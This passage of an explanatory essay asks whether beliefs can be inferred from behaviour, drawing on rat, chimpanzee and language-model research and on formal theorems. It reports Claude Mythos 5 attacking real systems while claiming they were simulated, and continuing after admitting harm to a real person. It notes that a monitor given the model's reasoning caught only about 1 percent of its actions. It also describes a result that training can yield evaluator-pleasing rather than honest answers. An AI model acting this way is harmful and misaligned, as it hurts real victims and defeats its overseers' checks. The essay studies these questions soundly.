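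The stated beliefs also affected other models. Anthropic checked whether one of its automated monitors would have caught the incident with the published software. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when given the actions alone. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful acts as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation.

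### The warning from ape-language research

A year before these incidents, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compared research on scheming by AI systems with the ape-language research of the 1970s. Scheming here means the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a system's developers didn't intend. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers in both fields attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They want researchers to state their hypotheses and use proper control conditions, which Terrace did too late with Nim.

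Anthropic's July statement is a good example of this problem. The company took an agent's words as a report of its beliefs, much as admirers of signing apes had done, and withdrew the claim after examining the record more closely. The complaint about theory also still applies. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and terms such as "rationalising" and "motivated reasoning" suggest a human process that the experiments don't establish. A model that had merely learned to produce a reason before each step would also produce bad reasons when no good ones were available.

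The complaint about anecdotes applies much less to the later work. The incidents were a handful of striking stories, but the investigators replayed them with evidence added, removed and reversed, and compared the results with unedited replays, which nobody could have done with Washoe and the swan. Summerfield and several of his co-authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, whose investigation used 225 simulated continuations for each model.

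Attributing too much to a model can also make it look less dangerous. In July, Anthropic attributed a belief to Claude that made the attacks look like honest mistakes. Doubting that Claude held this belief made them look worse, and the harmful acts were on record whatever it believed.

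## What can be proved about inferring beliefs from behaviour

Mythos 5 may have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, or because it gave little weight to the harm. Many combinations of beliefs and desires lead to the same act, and some researchers have tried to prove how far behaviour can narrow down the possibilities. They often imagine an observer who knows far more about an agent's behaviour than anyone knows about a real animal's, such as what the agent would do in every possible situation. If that observer can't infer something about the agent's beliefs or desires, no experimenter who only watches behaviour can.

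### Opposite goals, same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who already knows a person's whole policy π, meaning what the person would do in each situation. The observer wants to split this policy into two parts. The first is a reward function R, which gives each act in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. The second is a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's reasoning, including biases and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function fit the behaviour if

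p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p produces π when given R. They prove it in one line by choosing the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour therefore rules out no goal unless the observer assumes something about how the person reasons.

The same problem arises with a planner that seems less contrived. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If p and R fit the behaviour, then −p and −R fit it too, because the two minus signs cancel.

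Suppose the rat with two levers presses the left lever for pellets until they make it ill, then switches to the right lever for sugar. The values below are invented.

| | Value of pellets (left) | Value of sugar (right) | Lever pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rat, before illness | 0.9 | 0.6 | Left |
| Ordinary rat, after illness | 0.1 | 0.6 | Right |
| Reversed rat, before illness | −0.9 | −0.6 | Left |
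| Reversed rat, after illness | −0.1 | −0.6 | Right |

Suppose an ordinary rat picks the food it values most, while a "reversed" rat hates both foods and always picks the one it hates more. The illness used to devalue pellets makes the reversed rat hate them less, so it also picks them less. Outcome devaluation therefore can't tell the two rats apart, even if the experimenter checks that the reversed rat now eats fewer pellets, because eating less of a food shows a weaker desire for it only in an animal that eats what it wants.

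It is tempting to dismiss the reversed rat as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Reversing both takes only a few extra symbols, so K is nearly the same for the two rats. Two stranger pairs are among the simplest of all. In one, the agent wants nothing and just follows π. In the other, it wants, in each situation, exactly the act that π prescribes. A program for any pair that fits can compute π, and a few more steps turn π into either of these, so

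K(strange pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c

where c is small in any programming language that can express those steps briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of a human being's goals and biases would be considerably longer. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. The agent that wants nothing and follows π is also close to a bare learned-contingency explanation, which is another reason not to let simplicity decide between that and a mental-state explanation.

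Their poker example shows how beliefs and goals can change together. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is even stronger, and she must call or fold. Suppose that calling wins or loses her $100 and folding changes nothing. If she wants money and judges from the cards that she has a 90 percent chance of winning, calling is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80

If Alice wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judges from his confidence that she has a 90 percent chance of losing, calling is also worth 80, so she calls either way. Watching more hands would probably tell these two Alices apart, since the cards and Bob's manner wouldn't always suggest opposite outcomes, but it would not tell either of them from her own reversal.

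People nevertheless judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these don't come from observation alone. Heyes and Dickinson's desire criterion relies on one such assumption, that an animal does less of an act when it wants the outcome less. This seems safe to assume about rats, because evolution probably wouldn't have produced an animal that hates food but reliably seeks it out. However, that reason comes from biology, not from the lever presses. One could also say that wanting something is the same as consistently seeking it, but then some rationality is part of what "wanting" means.

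### What an adaptable agent must have learned

More encouraging theorems start from the assumption that the agent does well. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it continues to do well when its environment changes. They assume that:

- the environment consists of variables linked by cause and effect
- the observer knows the utility U, the score that measures how good a decision is
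- the agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, which doesn't itself alter the variables that affect the score
- some changes to the environment would change which decision is best
- the agent knows what has changed

The changes can fix a variable at some value or shift it, for example, and an experimenter can also mix changes at random, making each with a certain probability. Let δ be the most that the agent's average score ever falls short of the best possible score after any of these changes. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such tasks, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of the environment, in which

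|P′ − P| ≤ γ(δ)

for each probability P in the true model and its estimate P′. The error limit γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. A perfect agent's decisions therefore reveal every causal link and probability among the variables that influence the score, including those the agent can't observe. "Almost all" leaves out finely balanced cases in which a variable happens to make no difference to the average score.

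The proof looks for the mixture of changes at which the agent's best decision switches. Suppose that a program scores a point for correctly predicting whether a lamp is on. The experimenter forces the lamp's switch up, and also forces the lamp itself off with probability m. If q is the chance that the lamp would otherwise be on, the program should predict "on" as long as

(1 − m) × q > 0.5

If the program changes its prediction when m reaches 0.375, then q must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. The experimenter then forces the switch down, and this time forces the lamp on with probability m. If the program changes its prediction from "off" to "on" when m reaches about 0.44, the lamp must be off 90 percent of the time when the experimenter leaves it alone. So moving the switch up raises the chance that the lamp is on from 10 to 80 percent, and the program's predictions could not have been right throughout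 unless it had somehow learned this. A record of how often the switch and the lamp were on together would not have shown which affected the other.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model has enough information to decide well after such changes. The main weakness of their theorem is that it requires an agent to do well after every possible change to its surroundings, which no animal or AI system does. They expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal a less complete model. Their theorem also excludes most tasks in which an agent acts on the world, such as pressing levers, although Ceriscioli and Mohan partly removed this restriction in 2025.

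### Agents that reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the full state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability of each outcome of an act depends only on the current state and doesn't change over time. The agent always chooses the same act given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

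Let P be the true probability that a certain act in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem is that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for n greater than 1. The proof gives the agent either-or goals and observes which half it pursues. Suppose that one press of a lever in five delivers a pellet. The agent can succeed by pressing ten times and getting more than r pellets, or by pressing ten times and getting at most r, but it has to commit itself with its first move. With r = 1, it should aim for more than one pellet, which happens 62 percent of the time. With r = 2, it should aim for at most two, which happens 68 percent of the time. An agent that switches at r = 2 reveals that the chance of a pellet is between about 16 and 26 percent, and longer sequences narrow the range.

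The guarantee requires very capable agents. To be sure of an estimate within 0.05 of the true one-in-five chance, the observer needs an agent that succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent on goals of 144 steps. But this is a worst-case requirement. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five acts, and recovered a fairly accurate model from their choices even when the agents failed completely at some goals. The average error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem.

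The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities. To get a pellet on the next press, a rat only needs to know which lever is more likely to deliver one, not how likely either is. The theorem also doesn't cover agents with only one goal. A rat that only keeps a running score of the food from each lever may therefore press the better lever every time without having learned what the theorem requires.

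Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can see only part of its surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to that case.

### Predicting acts in new settings

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even if an observer could work out an agent's beliefs from its behaviour in one setting, those beliefs might be of little help in predicting what it will do in another. They assume that the agent acts as if it has a causal model and chooses whatever that model predicts will score best. They also assume that the observer can see the scores, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the original setting.

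In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Doctors then consider using it for patients on a second drug that holds blood pressure at a fixed level. The researchers construct two causal models that match exactly for the original patients but differ for the new ones.

| | Good outcomes with A | Good outcomes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
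| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI system with the first model would choose B for the new patients, and one with the second would choose A. No amount of data about the original patients could show which model a system has.

The data still limit what the AI system can expect. Blood pressure was already at the fixed level in 40 percent of the original patients, and the observer knows how they responded. The AI system could expect anything of the other 60 percent. In the case least favourable to B, all of them do badly on B and well on A, so B's smallest possible advantage is

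P(level and good outcome with B) + P(level and bad outcome with A) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

In the case most favourable to B, its advantage is 0.8. The observer can rule out A only if the smallest advantage is above zero. It would have been if, for example, 90 percent of the original patients had been at that level, with 80 percent of all patients both at that level and doing well on B, and 60 percent at that level and doing badly on A. The smallest advantage would then be 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this condition and show that watching the agent in several settings can only tighten the limits. If the agent learns that something has changed but the observer doesn't know how, the observer can't rule out any act.

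Some beliefs can't be inferred even in the original setting. The observer can't tell whether the AI system thinks a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, which is one definition of fair treatment. Its beliefs about harm are a little easier to infer, but the success rates of 40 and 60 percent imply only that it believes between 0 and 40 percent of patients would do badly on B but well on A.

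These limits also depend on knowing the agent's goal. If the AI system privately pursues something other than the measured outcome, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, its behaviour with the original patients doesn't constrain its choice for the new ones.

### Training an agent to say what it believes

One could also try to learn an agent's beliefs by asking it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) examines whether developers can train an AI system to answer honestly about things they can't check. It defines an honest answer as the one that is most probable under the agent's own model, and it assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

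Suppose an engineer trains a system to judge whether computer programs are correct, and she marks every training answer accurately. An agent that reports what it believes about each program would earn full marks, but so would an agent that reports what the engineer would conclude. The two give different answers only when a program has a bug too subtle for her to notice, and the training set contained no such programs.

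Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favour one equally capable agent over another may produce an agent that aims to give answers the evaluator accepts rather than true ones. Throughout training, the same policies are best whether true answers or accepted answers are rewarded, so performance there can't favour either kind of agent. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the best possible score will repeat them.

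The first theorem shows that a dishonest agent is possible, but not that one is likely. It also applies only to methods that do not favour honest agents over equally capable dishonest ones, so it would not cover a method that did so by examining the agent's internal workings or for some other reason.

### How the results fit together

| | What the observer sees | What the observer assumes | What follows |
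|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Mindermann | Choices in every situation | Nothing about rationality | Any goal fits |
| Richens and Everitt | Decisions after every change of a certain kind | Nearly the best score on a known measure | An approximate causal model |
| Richens and colleagues | Choices for many long goals in one environment | Success close to the best possible | The approximate chance of each result of each act |
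| Bellot and colleagues | Decisions and outcomes in one or a few settings | A known goal, pursued rationally with an accurate model of those settings | Limits on acts elsewhere, sometimes too wide to be useful |
| Friedl and colleagues | Answers in training | The best possible score in training | Honesty elsewhere remains open |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer who knows an agent's complete policy still can't tell what the agent wants. This is compatible with the two theorems about world models, in which an observer can tell what the agent has learned, because that observer needs to know only that the agent succeeds. Someone can count how often an agent reaches a state without knowing whether it wants to be there. An agent that wanted to avoid every goal it was set, but reached them all anyway, would have to know as much about the world as an ordinary agent. Reversing both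 the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged, so the observer would recover the same world model from it.

Assuming rationality isn't enough either. Bellot and colleagues assume a perfectly rational agent with a known goal, but observe it in too few settings to predict what it will do in others. Observing a wider range of situations can't always make up for a weaker assumption about success or rationality, or vice versa.

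No animal experiment comes close to covering the range of situations these theorems require. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent with an accurate model might still do badly because it plans poorly, in which case their method could miss what it knows.

### World models and beliefs

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy for choosing actions can be seen as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues use the term in roughly this implicit sense. They prove that an observer could calculate the model from the agent's choices, but say explicitly that they don't claim the agent uses it to plan or knows what it contains.

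An agent could choose every act by looking it up in an enormous table that lists the right act for every goal and every history. This agent would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could calculate the world model from its choices. But no part of the agent would have to represent the chance of a pellet, or change when that chance changes. Philosophers who think of beliefs as internal representations would probably say that the agent has no beliefs. Those who define belief by how an agent is disposed to behave have much less reason to deny that it has them.

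The model in the main theorem must also be approximately true, since the agent has to succeed in the real environment, whereas a belief can be false. Richens and colleagues describe a variant for agents with mistaken models. If an agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, true or not. This is much closer to finding out what an agent believes, but it assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it. Older theorems of decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, have a similar limitation. They show that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules acts as if they had particular beliefs and desires, but acting this way isn't evidence that they have learned anything about the world. Richens and colleagues observe that one may be able to fit beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random.

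These theorems show that an agent can't successfully pursue many long goals without having learned how its environment works. But the probabilities they recover describe how an outcome depends on the situation and the act, which is the definition of a contingency. So a world model in the sense of these theorems isn't yet a belief, unless belief is only a matter of behaviour.

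## Whether a learned contingency can itself be a belief

One premise of the sceptical argument is that a history of reward can produce an act in an agent that believes nothing. But a rat that passes the two-lever test has learned that the left lever delivers pellets, and it presses that lever less when it no longer wants pellets. Some philosophers would call what the rat has learned a belief. If they are right, the learned-contingency explanation describes how the rat acquired the belief, and doesn't compete with the belief explanation. Others would first want to know how the rat behaves in other situations, or what is happening in its brain.

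### Predictable as a believer

According to Dennett, a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025). On this view, called interpretationism, it doesn't matter how the system works inside, so a mechanism built up by reward qualifies as well as any other. Saying that the rat believes the left lever delivers pellets describes a pattern in its behaviour, and the learned connection may produce that pattern.

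The best argument for this view is that we would miss some patterns in behaviour if we didn't talk about beliefs. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, draws on Dennett to imagine two observers watching an animal threatened by a predator. One knows a great deal about the animal's brain and can predict that it will move towards a tree and make climbing movements. But unless this prediction is almost perfect, the observer can't tell whether the animal will hold on tightly enough to escape. The other observer knows only what the animal believes and wants. She may have no idea whether it will climb, swim or lie still, but she can predict that it will do something to improve its chances, even though these acts may have nothing in common in the brain.

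The lever experiments are still useful on Dennett's view. A rat that relies on running scores keeps pressing for food it has come to dislike, so treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour badly. Running scores therefore remain an alternative to belief, but knowledge of what each lever delivers is compatible with it.

In her 1987 paper, Heyes complained that Dennett had not explained what belief descriptions are for. She read him as offering useful descriptions of animals, which AI researchers could treat as specifications for a machine with the same abilities. The machine's workings would then explain those abilities. But biologists already describe behaviour by its goals and the means of reaching them, and Dennett didn't show what describing beliefs adds.

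Heyes also found that Dennett's two guidelines for attributing beliefs conflict. One is to attribute them to systems that selection has designed well, and the other is to avoid doing so when a simpler mechanism explains the behaviour. Natural selection shaped the way bees remove their dead from the hive, but a response to oleic acid explains it, and Dennett preferred that explanation. Complex behaviour that animals learn in a laboratory is also a product of selection, in this case by reward, and is often hard to explain mechanically. Both guidelines seem to support attributing beliefs here, yet Dennett rejected that description without giving a reason that Heyes could find.

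This is a serious gap, because trained behaviour is the case where we want to know whether a learned contingency can be a belief. It doesn't refute interpretationism, though, because someone could keep Dennett's account of belief, drop his exception for the laboratory, and measure how well belief descriptions predict behaviour.

### Beliefs that reward creates

The philosopher Fred Dretske connected learning and belief more directly. In The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly*, Cameron Buckner describes Dretske's 1988 theory as taking instrumental learning to be the basic case of representation. Applied to a pigeon, the theory works roughly like this:

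1. The pigeon has an inner state that tends to occur when a red light is on.
2. Pecking brings grain when the light is on, so reward connects this state to pecking.
3. The state came to control pecking because it indicated the light. Indicating the light is now its job, and so it represents that the light is on.
4. If something else sets off the state, the pigeon pecks anyway, and the state misrepresents the situation.

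On this theory, a state's content helps explain behaviour, since what the state indicates is the reason it causes pecking. The theory also allows for mistakes, as any account of belief must. Because the history of reward gives the state its content, finding such a history is a reason to attribute a belief, whereas the sceptical argument treats it as a reason not to.

This account makes beliefs too easy to have. Even the rat with running scores would have something like a belief, despite failing the devaluation test, because reward has put one of its inner states in control of pressing.

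It also becomes easy for an animal to count as representing another's mental states. Suppose a subordinate chimpanzee has learned to avoid food that a dominant is facing, through an inner state that responds only to the dominant's line of gaze. The line of gaze matters to her because dominants go after food they see. If dominants had been blind and had found food by touch, their line of gaze would have been no use to her, and the state would never have come to control her behaviour. So the state's function is arguably to indicate seeing. Buckner notes that the theories of Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, which appeal to a state's biological function, could have the same consequence.

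By similar reasoning, Woodruff and Premack's chimpanzees might have represented the trainer's intention to keep the food just by learning to respond to white clothes. Buckner thinks researchers would be astonished if operant learning were all an animal needed to represent a belief, and that this can't be what they were arguing about.

### Many signs of one danger

Bennett's standard is more demanding. He would attribute the belief that P only if the behaviour occurs in a range of situations that we can't group together by anything simpler than P. If a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, we can describe all of its behaviour without mentioning food, so we have no reason to say that it believes food is near.

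Suppose that a ground squirrel runs to its burrow whenever a dark patch crosses the sky. "Dark patch, run" covers everything it does, so there is no need for a belief. An experimenter then discovers that the squirrel also runs when it smells a fox, when the grass rustles, when another squirrel calls, when the birds suddenly go quiet, and so on for dozens of signs. She might find any of the following:

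- The signs have nothing in common, and the squirrel has a collection of separate habits.
- The signs share a simple feature that she had missed, such as a faint smell, and the squirrel has one habit.
- The signs have only one thing in common, which is that each is evidence of a predator nearby.

In the last case, according to Bennett, she may say that the squirrel believes there is a predator nearby. The squirrel can be wrong, for example when it runs from a kite, because the situation only has to resemble others in which there really is a predator. Running to the same burrow every time is enough if the signs of a predator vary.

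The rule doesn't depend on how the squirrel came to respond to the signs. It may have learned about each one through a narrow escape. Under this rule, a single learned contingency is not a belief, but a large family of them might be.

Bennett himself raised the most awkward case for this view. An animal's brain might contain thousands of mechanisms, each connecting one kind of input to one kind of output, with nothing responsible for the overall pattern. He was sometimes inclined to say that the animal would still have the belief, but he left the question open. It is also unclear when a belief is the simpler description. One can always list the signs instead ("dark patch or fox smell or rustle"), and Bennett admits that he has no general account of what makes one hypothesis "lower" than another. A list of dozens of signs is clumsy, but the rule sets no length at which the belief becomes simpler.

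Bennett's standard for beliefs about beliefs is even stricter. Suppose the squirrel calls and the others escape, some by running and some by freezing. It may want them to believe a predator is near, or it may only want them not to be eaten. To tell these aims apart, Bennett imagines an object that animals can eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts, depending on what they need at the time. If an animal called whenever the others could use the object in any of these ways, we could best describe its aim as letting them know the object is there. Bennett thought this might be beyond any actual nonhuman animal, but he was unsure how pessimistic to be, because some observations of chimpanzees looked suggestive and researchers still had many experiments to do.

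### Beliefs as inner states

Many philosophers think that behaviour is only evidence of belief. On this realist view, a belief is a state inside the agent, and two agents could behave in the same way although only one had it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that a theory is about beliefs and desires only if it describes states that

- have contents, so that we can ask, for instance, whether they are true
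- have causal powers
- mostly obey the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want.

Bennett's thousands of mechanisms are a good argument for this view. If nothing in the animal stands for a predator, it is hard to see how a belief about a predator could make it run. The enormous table that would satisfy the theorem about world models raises the same doubt. Bennett can reply that explaining an act by a belief is different from giving its cause, but many people who say an animal ran because it believed something mean to give the cause.

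Realists can accept that learned contingencies can be beliefs. A running score causes pressing and perhaps has some content, but it doesn't fit the generalisations, since the rat keeps working for food it no longer wants. A stored connection between the left lever and pellets could meet all three conditions. Whether the rat has learned a belief depends on the form in which it stores what it has learned, and the devaluation test provides good but indirect evidence of that form.

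One objection is that people understood each other's beliefs for thousands of years without knowing anything about brains. If neuroscientists found that the human brain stores facts in a less orderly way than Fodor expected, few of us would conclude that nobody had ever believed anything. A realist can avoid this objection by requiring less structure, but the less he requires, the closer his position comes to Bennett's.

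### What it takes to represent seeing

Buckner argues that the dispute over mindreading in animals depends on the same choice. Any inner state correlates more closely with the immediate evidence than with what that evidence is about, so a chimpanzee's state will correlate better with the dominant's line of gaze than with what the dominant sees. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content, and it also arises for our own idea of a cow. Without a solution, a theory of representation implies that nobody represents anything beyond appearances.

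Researchers who use different solutions can therefore accept every experimental result and still disagree. A subordinate that reliably avoids food in a dominant's line of gaze may well represent seeing by Dretske's 1988 standard. The standard that Penn and Povinelli suggested in 2007 also requires her to group together situations that look quite different because the same mental state lies behind them. Lurz requires her to understand that things can look different from how they are. An experiment can show which of these abilities she has, but not which of them are necessary for representing seeing.

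Butterfill and Apperly had argued that an animal has a theory of mind if it predicts others' behaviour using an intermediate state, in the way Whiten proposed. In the Brains Blog symposium, the philosopher Tad Zawidzki objected that an animal could use such a state without thinking of it as mental. Butterfill agreed that the criterion was not sufficient, since the intermediate state might be something like having swallowed a substance. He still thought there were other reasons to call their account a theory of mind.

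Buckner concludes that researchers should either stop talking about representation and compare precise models, or say what they think representation is. He suggests drawing on an earlier theory of Dretske's, published in 1986, on which whether an animal represents something depends on how it would go on learning. A chimpanzee represents seeing if she can learn new signs of it, combine them with the old ones and stop relying on signs that mislead her, so that over time her judgements come closer to what others see. She can represent seeing and still make mistakes, and there need not be a sharp line between representing it and not representing it.

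This leads to new experiments, one of which would test whether chimpanzees can learn that a blind rival's gaze is harmless. In another, a subordinate would see the barriers from one position and the food from a second, but never both at once, and she could not see the dominant's eyes from either position. She would have to combine the two views to choose safely.

A sceptic could answer that the chimpanzee might learn only about line of gaze rather than about seeing. Buckner replies that she has no need to track line of gaze for its own sake, because it is the dominant's seeing the food that gets her beaten. He doesn't think this argument works in every case. For example, chimpanzees choose stones of suitable weight for cracking nuts, but they may represent only the effort of lifting them, which they have reason to care about in itself.

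His reply is weaker if line of gaze is such a good sign of seeing that a chimpanzee rarely has any reason to improve on it. Still, on his theory the question is partly about what chimpanzees can learn, and experiments can help to answer that, though they can't show that his theory is right.

### Beliefs in AI systems

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply several of these theories to language agents, programs that give a language model a memory and a way to make plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a file of English sentences recording its observations and goals. One resident had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the others and asked what activities they would like.

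An interpretationist should say that this agent had beliefs and desires, because it is hard to make sense of its conversations without mentioning the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the agent also meets Fodor's conditions, since the sentences have contents and affect what it does. But if believing something involves a disposition to have conscious experiences, an agent without consciousness is at best a borderline case. And if beliefs are whatever plays a certain role in the scientific theory of the human mind, language agents may be too unlike us to have any. On some theories that define belief by behaviour, even a simple reinforcement learner would have beliefs.

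However, a sentence in an agent's files or reasoning may not control its actions. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated, and signs that they were real changed what it wrote much more than what it did. Direct questions would not help either. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a behavioural standard, on which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, Mythos 5 usually said, after a few clarifications, that its attack would harm a real person, but it carried on attacking. By this standard it apparently believed that the victim was real, but the answer is much less certain on a theory that requires beliefs to guide action.

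In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) discusses how researchers might read beliefs and goals from a model's internal workings. He says many theories of content rely on the information a state carries, how the system uses it, or both. In one experiment on use, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as if its belief had changed. But when completing a sentence that began "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome would presumably make both connections.

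Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it fits together logically and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
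- **Use:** the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in deciding what to write.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a program has detected a model's beliefs. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true sentences from false ones. It was right more than 80 percent of the time on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not". The probe had probably been detecting something other than what the model treated as true.

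To test whether a model uses its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry", a researcher could shift that representation towards falsehood, then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using the representation. The test resembles outcome devaluation, except that the researcher directly changes the supposed belief rather than the desire.

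Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because they thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. That was more reasonable in 2024 than it is now, when models act for hundreds of steps at a time. Herrmann and Levinstein also say that uniformity is a practical requirement. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would find them hard to read. So a model that fails the uniformity requirement doesn't necessarily lack beliefs.

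In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use behaviour to measure how well models meet the interpretationist's standard for belief. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 differently worded questions, giving a probability for some and a decision or a bet for others.

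Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number z between 0 and 1, which they treat as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision they assume that

ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = a + b × ln[z / (1 − z)]

where a and b depend on the question. Suppose that for one question about testing a patient, a is 2.8 and b is 4. A model that gives the patient a 40 percent chance of having the disease should then recommend the test about 76 percent of the time, and one that gives a 25 percent chance should do so about 17 percent of the time.

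Smolin and Wilder estimated the hidden number z from a model's answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve them. For the best models, the predictions were also fairly accurate for kinds of question and areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula.

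This partly answers Heyes's complaint that Dennett gave scientists too little guidance, since it measures how much a belief description helps to predict. But a simple program that calculated one risk score from a patient's records, and answered every question from that score, would pass easily. An interpretationist could accept that the program has one very limited kind of belief. A realist would say that the test has found a consistent number, and that calling it a belief needs further argument. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether interpretationism is true.

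Chalmers suspects that such disagreements are partly verbal, because there are several notions of belief and a system may satisfy some but not others. For many purposes he would use broader terms that don't imply a mind. Even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. He thinks people can still really disagree about which systems have the states each notion describes.
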